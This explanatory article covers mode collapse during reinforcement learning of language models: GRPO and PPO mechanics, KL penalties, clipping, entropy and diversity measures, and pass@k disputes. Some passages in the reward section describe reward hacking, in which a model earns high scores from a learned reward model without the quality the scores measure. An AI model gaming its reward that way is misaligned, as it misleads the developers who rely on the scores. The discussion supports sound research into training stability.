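# Mode collapse in long reinforcement-learning runs on language models

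## How reinforcement learning updates a language model

Mode collapse is a language model's loss of valid alternatives. A model that could reach an answer by several routes, or begin a story in many ways, comes to produce one or two of them almost every time. The problem comes up most often with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this stage for mathematics and programming, and they run it for a long time. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a run of 10,400 weight updates. Each update is small, and most training recipes limit its size, but how far a long series of updates can move the model depends on which versions of the model the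 limit compares.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy. Training can make a response more or less likely, and mode collapse is one pattern these changes can follow.

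### One training step

Many recipes for training reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less compute and memory. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. A GRPO training step works as follows.

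1. The training program saves a copy of the current model. This copy, the sampling policy, writes a group of responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A scorer gives every response a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The result is the response's advantage: how much better it did than the average attempt at the same prompt.
4. The optimiser updates the weights, raising the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowering it for responses with a negative one.
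5. The program discards the batch and starts again, with the updated model as the new sampling policy.

If only one of the group's four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the correct response an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so a clumsy or irrelevant sentence in the correct response is reinforced as strongly as the decisive one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the update multiplies the direction in weight space that makes a token more likely by a number for how good the outcome was.

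Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (0.43 in the example, which turns 0.75 into about 1.73). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) omits this step because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, and calls the resulting variant Dr. GRPO. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore filters out such prompts and keeps sampling until the batch is full. GRPO saves memory by using the group mean as its baseline, whereas PPO normally uses a separate value model that is often as large as the policy.

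The updating stage may include several updates on the same batch of responses. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. *DAPO* sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, 8,192 in all, and divided them into 16 mini-batches with one update each. Papers count steps differently, which affects comparisons of run length. A training step properly means the whole round of sampling, scoring and updating, but *DeepSeek-R1* counts each update as a step. Like *DAPO*, it made 16 updates per batch, so its 10,400 steps equal 650 rounds.

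### Where the reward comes from

For mathematics and code, a program can check the response by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the submitted code against test cases. *DAPO* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the outcome, so a correct answer earns the same reward however the model reached it. Relying on automatic checks also restricts the training material. *DeepSeek-R1* excludes mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

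No program can check whether a summary is good or a reply helpful, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then fitted a reward model to their choices. Such a model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured what happens beyond that range by training policies with increasing amounts of optimisation against the same reward model. With light optimisation, human judges liked the summaries better. With more, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with their preferences.

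Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores without the quality the scores are meant to measure. To avoid this, DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks. They had to use them for general helpfulness, but *DeepSeek-R1* adds preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Three copies of the model

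Up to three copies of the same language model take part in a training step. The *current policy* is the one whose weights the optimiser is changing. The *sampling policy* is the copy that wrote the present batch of responses, and the next training step replaces it. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. (Some recipes replace the reference model too, at much longer intervals.)

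Two constraints can hold the current policy back, and they compare it with different copies.

| Constraint | Compares the current policy with | Age of that copy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step clipping | the sampling policy | less than one training step |
| KL penalty | the reference model | usually the whole run so far |

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, from its value under the sampling policy. The KL penalty grows as the current policy moves away from the starting model, which serves as the reference. Some methods subtract the penalty from the reward, as the early work on human preferences did, while others, such as GRPO, add it directly to the training loss. Without the penalty, the objective does not include the starting model.

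The term "KL penalty" can refer to two different things. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but theirs measured the distance from the sampling policy. It served the same purpose as clipping and performed somewhat worse, with a best average score of 0.74 on seven robotics tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping. In work on language models, "KL penalty" nearly always means a penalty on the distance from the reference model.

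### Probability ratio, entropy and KL divergence

Clipping depends on the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55, its ratio is 1.1. At the start of every batch, all the ratios equal 1 because the two policies are still identical.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. For a policy p over answers y, it is −Σ p(y) log p(y). It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is zero only when the two are identical.

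Suppose a prompt has three good answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The table compares the reference model with three possible later policies, using natural logarithms.

| | A | B | C | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Narrowed policy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
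| Reordered policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| Policy without C | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The reordered policy is farther from the reference model than the narrowed policy is, but it has lost no variety. Moving a long way from the reference model during a long run is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has collapsed.

The bottom row shows that the order of the two distributions matters in KL divergence. The policy has completely stopped giving one good answer, but its divergence from the reference model is still only 0.22. The sum weights each answer by the policy's probability, so an answer that the policy never gives adds nothing to it. If the two distributions were swapped, the divergence would be infinite. The KL penalty in standard recipes uses the order in the table.

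Summing over all possible responses is infeasible when a response runs to thousands of tokens, so training programs average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in the sampled text, and estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens alone. *DeepSeekMath* uses the estimate u − log u − 1 for each token, where u is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative, and it is zero when both models give the token the same probability.

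### How the KL penalty came in and went out

Training on human preferences used both PPO's clipping and a KL penalty from the beginning. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with PPO and added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty was meant to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. On tasks that rewarded a style of writing, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave the first two purposes again, and described the entropy bonus as "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode". OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a clip range of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.02. Its runs were short by later standards, with 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500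 training steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) still used both the clip and the KL penalty, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* cut the coefficient to 0.001, replaced the reference model every 400 updates, and in one stage set the clip range to 10, fifty times the usual value. In March 2025, *DAPO*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* all dropped the KL penalty but kept the clip. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in omitting the penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left it out "to encourage exploration". However, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open models on reasoning, kept both constraints.

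The three March papers gave different reasons. *DAPO* says that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from its starting point. A model learning to reason at length can diverge a great deal from that point anyway, so *DAPO* concludes that the restriction "is not necessary".

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. The penalty guards against errors from a reward model, which learns from text that the reference model wrote and becomes unreliable as the policy moves away. A program that checks answers stays equally accurate however far the policy moves. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses, and may improve the results.

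Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. The version without the penalty had the best average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and its responses grew longest. The researchers added that both forms of the penalty slowed training, used computation and gave developers more settings to tune. Their main recipe omits the penalty. It also makes only one policy update per batch, so the probability ratios stay at 1 and the clip, nominally 0.2, has almost no effect.

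In these recipes, any remaining limit on how much the policy can change is relative to a copy less than one training step old. That left it unclear how far a model can move from its starting point over hundreds or thousands of steps, and whether it loses good answers in the process.

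## What counts as mode collapse, and what the measures show

Training is meant to narrow a model's outputs somewhat. A model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied without losing anything of value. Researchers have to separate this ordinary convergence from three kinds of collapse to find out whether a long run makes a model lose good answers.

In ordinary convergence, probability moves from wrong answers to right ones, and the right ones keep their relative shares. Entropy collapse is a fall of entropy to near zero, whatever the lost answers were worth. Mode collapse is a loss of variety among the correct responses. Training collapse is a sudden fall in the reward itself. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, count a run as collapsed when the reward drops below half its value within 50 updates and stays there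 for at least ten. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training against an automatic check.)

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and four wrong ones. The starting model is right 40 per cent of the time, and three in five of its correct answers are A.

| Policy | A | B | Each wrong answer | Accuracy | Total entropy | Entropy among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
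| Starting model | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary convergence | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| Mode collapse | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Entropy collapse | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Training collapse | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.2475 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.67 |

In this example, ordinary convergence cuts total entropy by 40 per cent, but B still makes up two in five of the correct answers. The mode-collapsed policy keeps more entropy but has almost lost B, so someone who tracked only total entropy would worry about the wrong run. Entropy collapse implies the loss of B, because a single answer then holds nearly all the probability, but a policy can lose B long before its entropy gets that low.

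Because responses are long texts that can differ in many ways, a definition of mode collapse also has to specify which differences count. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) group correct and validly reasoned responses by their core solution strategy. They calculate the effective number of modes as the exponential of the entropy of the strategies' shares, which is 2 if two strategies are equally common and close to 1 if one dominates. In the table, this number falls from 1.96 for the starting model to 1.10 after mode collapse. Under their definition, a policy collapses when training leaves it with a substantially smaller effective set of strategies and suppresses some that the initial policy used with non-negligible probability. The probability of the suppressed strategies need not reach zero, and in a language model it generally never does. A model that settles on one wording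 for each strategy but keeps using the same range of strategies has not collapsed under this definition.

### Why entropy falls when a model improves

The example follows from an identity that Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove for any reward that is either 0 or 1. Write ρ for the accuracy, p⁺ for the distribution over correct responses alone, and p⁻ for the distribution over wrong ones. Each correct response then has probability ρp⁺(y) and each wrong one (1 − ρ)p⁻(y), so the entropy is

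H = −Σ ρp⁺(y) log[ρp⁺(y)] − Σ (1 − ρ)p⁻(y) log[(1 − ρ)p⁻(y)],

where the first sum runs over correct responses and the second over wrong ones. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and p⁺ adds up to 1. The first sum therefore becomes −ρ log ρ + ρH(correct), and the second splits in the same way. Collecting the terms gives

H = h(ρ) + ρH(correct) + (1 − ρ)H(wrong),

with h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), the uncertainty about whether the response will be right. For the starting model in the table, the three terms are 0.673, 0.269 and 0.832. After ordinary convergence they are 0.325, 0.606 and 0.139. H(correct) and H(wrong) have not changed at all, and the whole fall comes from the change in accuracy.

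For long responses, h(ρ) is negligible because it cannot exceed 0.69, so total entropy is close to an average of H(correct) and H(wrong) weighted by accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on competition mathematics and found that H(wrong) was usually several times H(correct). A problem has many more wrong solutions than correct ones. Each gain in accuracy therefore shifts weight from the larger term to the smaller one and lowers the total, even if the model keeps every correct solution it had. Huang and colleagues conclude that the entropies of two models are comparable only when their accuracies are similar. They also say that this shift cannot account for the losses of diversity that other researchers have measured, which require a fall in H(correct).

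### Token entropy

Token entropy, the per-token average that training programs log, takes little compute and is available at every step. It gives an early sign of a general loss of unpredictability, but it cannot show which responses have become more predictable. Averaging over length also makes choices between strategies hard to detect. An even choice between two strategies has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), which adds only 0.0007 to the average over a 1,000-token response. A policy may therefore still be choosing between two strategies when its token entropy is near zero, and high token entropy may reflect only varied phrasing.

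The accuracy effect also appears in average token entropy. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six reinforcement-learning methods and found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones under every method at both sizes. Because the failures might have come from harder questions, they repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight failed and eight successful responses. Failed responses still had higher entropy in all 12 combinations of method and size, and the difference was clear in ten.

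Their runs also show that token entropy follows performance only loosely. Clip-Cov, a method that restrains the updates most responsible for lowering entropy, ended the 3-billion-parameter comparison with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy. It kept 96.0 per cent of the starting model's effective number of strategies. GTPO, another of the six methods, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training and still scored 61.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 48.6 per cent for the untrained model. But GTPO also kept the smallest share of strategies, 83.7 per cent, so its near-zero entropy coincided with a loss of strategies that its accuracy did not reveal.

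### Counting different correct answers

The direct way to measure mode collapse is to count the different kinds of correct response. Yu and colleagues found fewer kinds after training in every usable run. The smaller policies kept between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent of their effective strategies, and the larger ones kept between 85.9 and 96.2 per cent. These losses are modest, and they come from runs that made a single pass over 8,000 problems with one random seed. The measure also depends on the accuracy of the language model that judged which solutions were valid.

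Counting the distinct correct answers in K attempts has a different weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count rises with accuracy. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 5 per cent of the time. In eight attempts, it finds 0.67 distinct correct answers on average. If training raises the first answer's rate to 88 per cent and cuts the second's to 2 per cent, the average rises to 1.15, even though the second answer's share of correct answers has fallen from a half to about a fiftieth.

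Their alternative is the probability that two correct responses, drawn at random, belong to different modes. This probability is 1 − Σq², where q is each mode's share of the correct responses. In the example, it falls from 0.50 to 0.04. Calculating it requires at least two correct responses per problem, so it usually can't be used on problems that the model hardly ever solves.

To avoid relying on a judge, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program both checks each answer and identifies its mode. The tasks include graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task with three reinforcement-learning methods, repeating each run with five seeds. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than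 one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO that number was as low as 22.

Commercial models were narrower still. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 right, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. None of the seven commercial models tested reached 1.5 effective modes, on problems with up to 355 known solutions. Across the first three difficulty levels, they answered 99.1 per cent of questions correctly, with a diversity score of 0.232. The most diverse model under 2 billion parameters had a diversity score of 0.570 but answered only 27.3 per cent correctly. The tests had no earlier versions of the commercial models for comparison, so they don't establish whether reinforcement learning caused the narrow output.

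### Losing the opening of a solution

Researchers can list every solution to an arithmetic puzzle in advance and so detect the ones a model never produces. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9, to reach a target, such as 24. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on such puzzles with PPO, sampled 320 responses to each of 150 test problems, and calculated the share of all valid solutions that appeared.

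| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Variety first rose, because the untrained model seldom wrote its answers in the required format, and then fell by two thirds. Comparing only the first and last rows would show a slight gain. On the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions found dropped from 0.564 to 0.286, so the fall does not come only from hard problems that the model stopped solving. A separate public model trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, with pass@1 rising from 0.121 to 0.429 while the share of solutions found fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

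Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had forgotten how to carry out the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. They found that it had become better at finishing solutions it no longer started. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, and gave the model only that opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". Without the opening, the model at step 275 completed a solution in the chosen group in 1.8 per cent of attempts. With it, the model succeeded in 21.2 per cent, up from 11.3 per cent with the same openings at step 50. For groups that had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 samples per problem at step 275, the later model completed 52.9 per cent of its attempts when given the opening.

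Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation instead. They compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with its SimpleRL-Zoo version, trained with the recipe that kept both the clip and the KL penalty. Across six benchmarks, this entropy fell from 1.063 to 0.744 nats, and the proportion of distinct calculation sequences fell from 0.780 to 0.444. On a word problem about biscuits, the base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up the same forward equation in 53 of them.

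The narrowing does not happen in every model. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on worked examples and on comparisons between better and worse responses before reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 rose from 0.447 after the worked examples to 0.613 at the end of training, while its first-calculation entropy fell only slightly, from 1.189 to 1.137 nats.

### Differences in wording

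Other measures compare the texts themselves. N-gram diversity counts how many short runs of consecutive tokens differ between responses. Embedding diversity uses a second network to turn each response into a vector that represents its content, then measures the distance between the vectors. Both work on any kind of text, including stories and conversation, where no program can identify a solution strategy. N-gram diversity takes little compute but counts a rephrased solution as a new one. Embedding diversity ignores some rephrasing, but the differences it detects depend on the second network's training.

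*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports n-gram diversity, embedding diversity and a third measure based on the equations in each response, all for correct answers only. After GRPO training, all three were lower than for the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, n-gram diversity fell from 0.446 to 0.291, embedding diversity from 0.032 to 0.016 and equation diversity from 0.592 to 0.382.

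The three measures can also disagree. Another training method in the same comparison, labelled "Unlikely", had an n-gram diversity of 0.244 on GSM8K, lower than GRPO's, and an embedding diversity of 0.100, three times the base model's. Its equation diversity, 0.412, was between GRPO's and the base model's. Depending on the measure, this method made the model either more or less varied than the base model, so one of these figures alone is not enough to establish whether modes survived.

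### Does the trained model solve fewer problems?

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k depends mostly on the hardest problems. With 256 attempts, a success rate of 1 per cent gives a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, while a rate of 0.01 per cent gives 2.5 per cent. Pass@k therefore detects problems that a model has almost stopped solving. It does not detect the loss of a second solution when the first still works, as happened with the biscuit problem, where both models had a perfect pass@64.

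Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, measuring the share of problems each model solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models had overtaken them by k = 256. They took this to mean that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones, and can shrink the set of problems it can solve.

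Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the inference drawn from it. If a problem yields one success in eight training samples, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but they can lower it by concentrating the policy. In their run of 20 passes over the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 per cent after the fifth pass to 37.7 per cent after the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

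In the same study, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. The total can therefore fall even when the model gains the ability to solve new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit on what a model can learn to solve to the learning signal. Problems just beyond the model's reach produce no correct samples, so there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. The paper argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend this limit.

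A more basic objection is that the curves may not really cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. Yang required evidence of both a lead at small k and a deficit at large k, with error bounds that hold for the whole curve at once. Of nine public models tested at their usual response lengths, only one passed, and narrowly; none passed after a correction for testing several models. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had relied on. However, most of these tests had too few problems to detect a small loss, so they do not settle whether the curves cross for those models.

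The token limit on responses also mattered. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6 per cent of its responses and its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, in 12.2 per cent. Unfinished responses count as wrong, so the limit lowered the base model's score more and hid the crossing. The crossing became statistically clear only with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four models at that longer limit on 1,060 competition problems outside their training data. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters led their base models at k = 1 but trailed them at k = 128. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 percentage points ahead to 2.0 behind, and ProRL went from 11.4 ahead to 2.1 behind. Of the two models with 7 billion parameters, one stayed ahead throughout and the other ended level. In four further GRPO runs, all from one small base model, the trained versions fell behind at around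 k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. The crossing that Yue and colleagues described therefore occurs in some models, but it is small and not general.

Training made the model better at some hard problems and worse at others. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts; the trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The deficit at large k came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model no longer did. On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its response and gave the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

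This seems to conflict with the Countdown result, where a few words of an opening were enough, but the two experiments cover different cases. Zhou and Li mostly supplied openings that the model avoided, and only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after a Countdown opening. Yang examined the few problems that the model had stopped solving altogether, which need long chains of reasoning. Training can leave a neglected approach usable on one problem while locking the model into an error on another.

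### Starting models with little variety left

A model can also lose variety before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually first train it to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning, then continue from the version with the highest pass@1. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this rule on a 3-billion-parameter coding model in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They took versions that had made between 1 and 5.8 passes over the worked solutions and trained each with GRPO for 400 steps, using three seeds.

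Before reinforcement learning, the longest-trained version had the highest pass@1, at 18.7 per cent against 15.1 per cent for the shortest-trained. Its entropy at the start of a response was lower, at 0.120 nats against 0.227. Pass@64 was between 0.90 and 0.93 for all versions, so they could solve about the same problems. Reinforcement learning reversed the order. The shortest-trained version reached a peak pass@10 of 0.806, while the longest-trained reached only 0.481.

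Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to groups of samples that all earn the same reward and therefore provide no training signal. With eight samples per problem, more than half the groups contain no correct response when accuracy is below 8.3 per cent. In one run, the accuracy of the longest-trained version fell from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2.0 per cent at step 200, when about 85 per cent of groups would have contained no correct response. A larger coding model stayed well above the threshold, and all its versions finished with similar scores.

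The collapse mainly lowered the probability of sampling a correct program. Pass@10 for the failing run fell from 0.527 to 0.176 and then recovered to 0.331, which would be hard to explain if the model could no longer produce the solutions. In a fuller evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the loss was milder, from 0.700 before reinforcement learning to 0.553 after it. The model could still solve most of the problems it could solve before, but a user who asked once would seldom have seen a correct program.

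### When the reward collapses

YSS and colleagues found that entropy rose sharply when the reward collapsed, although low entropy is the usual warning sign of a failing run. They trained two 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics and question-answering, using settings they knew to be unstable. The reward collapsed after about 160 to 600 updates, depending on the model and the data. Each time, the model stopped answering correctly and became less certain of every next token.

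To test whether the rise in entropy was more than a symptom, researchers estimated how each token's update would change entropy and discarded the updates that would raise it most. All four combinations of model and data stayed stable throughout the experiment. When the researchers also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, the runs collapsed earlier than with no filter, in one case after about 250 updates instead of about 500. Whether discarding updates protects a run therefore depends on the direction of the entropy change.

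An alarm triggered only by low entropy would have missed these failures. But entropy does not always rise when reward falls. In Aphale and Liu's failing run, accuracy declined over 150 steps while entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats. Monitoring therefore requires both an upper and a lower limit on entropy, and a separate alarm for reward.

Response length and format can serve as further checks. In one of Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the proportion with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Reward, length and format can all stay normal while a model gives the same solution every time, so they may not reveal mode collapse among correct answers. Detecting it requires sampling repeatedly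 on a fixed set of problems and sorting the correct responses by strategy.

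## What clipping limits in a single update, and what it leaves free

Recipes that omit the KL penalty rely on per-step clipping alone. Once a token's probability has moved outside the permitted range, moving it further no longer improves the clipped objective, but the probability can still move.

### The clipped objective

For each token in a batch, PPO and GRPO maximise

L = min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

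where r is the token's probability ratio, A is its advantage and ε is the clip range, usually 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The minimum then selects the smaller of the two products. The optimiser follows the gradient of L, the direction in weight space in which L rises fastest, so a token influences the update only if L still changes when r does.

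| Advantage | Ratio | L | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | rA | Gradient raises its probability |
| Positive | above 1.2 | 1.2A | No gradient |
| Positive | below 0.8 | rA | Gradient raises its probability, back towards the range |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | rA | Gradient lowers its probability |
| Negative | below 0.8 | 0.8A | No gradient |
| Negative | above 1.2 | rA | Gradient lowers its probability, back towards the range |

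The gradient vanishes in only two of these cases: when the probability of a token with a positive advantage has already risen by more than 20 per cent, and when the probability of a token with a negative advantage has already fallen by more than 20 per cent. If a ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the gradient so that training can correct it. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested the objective without the minimum on simulated control tasks, and it performed extremely badly.

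In the last row, the gradient also grows with the ratio. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10 contributes a gradient ten times as large as it would at a ratio of 1, and the clipped objective does not limit this growth.

### Why a ratio can leave the range

Clipping acts only after a token's probability ratio has left the clipping range, so a single large update can take the ratio from 1.1 to 1.5. The ratio can then rise further even when the token contributes no gradient, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that raises one token's probability often raises the probability of similar tokens elsewhere. The optimiser's momentum also carries part of the previous updates into the next one.

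Wang and colleagues proved that an out-of-range ratio moves further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch still points that way and the update is small enough. They checked a million samples from their control tasks, and this condition held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Some ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Those figures come from much smaller networks than language models, but language models also have shared weights and are trained using optimisers with momentum.

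The clip also does not directly limit changes in the probabilities of tokens that the sampling policy could have chosen but did not. Suppose the next token could be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the sampling policy chose A. An update then leaves A at 0.50, raises B to 0.499 and cuts C to 0.001. The ratio for A is still 1, so the clip does not act, even though C is now 200 times less likely. The KL divergence of the sampling policy from the new one is 0.91, and it grows without limit as C approaches zero. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three options. In long responses, nearly every position follows a unique stretch of text, so a batch rarely contains a second sample with C after the same text, which would make the clip apply to C.

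Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 method that PPO simplified, maximises the average of rA while explicitly keeping the average KL divergence between the sampling policy and the new one below a threshold δ. This divergence sums over every possible token, so it would include the fall of C. Schulman and colleagues note that TRPO solves this problem only approximately, and they designed PPO to be similarly reliable with a simpler calculation. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes TRPO as highly inefficient because it must solve a constrained problem at every update. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, classify PPO, GRPO and DAPO as methods that enforce no explicit limit on this divergence, and add that computing it in full is often infeasible for a language model because its vocabulary is so large.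 TRPO's limit also resets with each batch, because it applies only to the distance from the sampling policy.

A theorem in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, but its proof assumes that the ratio of every possible token stays inside the clip range, which clipping does not ensure. The theorem states that PPO with a clip range of 0.2 keeps the entropy at each position between 80 and 120 per cent of its previous value. In the example with A, B and C, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.70, or 68 per cent of its previous value, without any clipping.

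### When the learning rate is the real limit

Every batch starts with all ratios at 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point, so they have the same gradient. The first update is therefore the same as it would have been without clipping, however large it is.

In recipes with only one update per batch, such as those of *DeepSeekMath* and Hu and colleagues, the clip therefore almost never acts, though small numerical differences between the sampling and training software can still move a ratio. The size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate, which scales every update to the weights.

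The clip matters more when the optimiser reuses a batch. In Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, which made several passes over each batch, removing the clip without adding a penalty cut the average score from 0.82 to −0.39. A random policy scores zero, and the average fell below that because of a very bad result on one task. Clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 gave average scores of 0.76 and 0.70.

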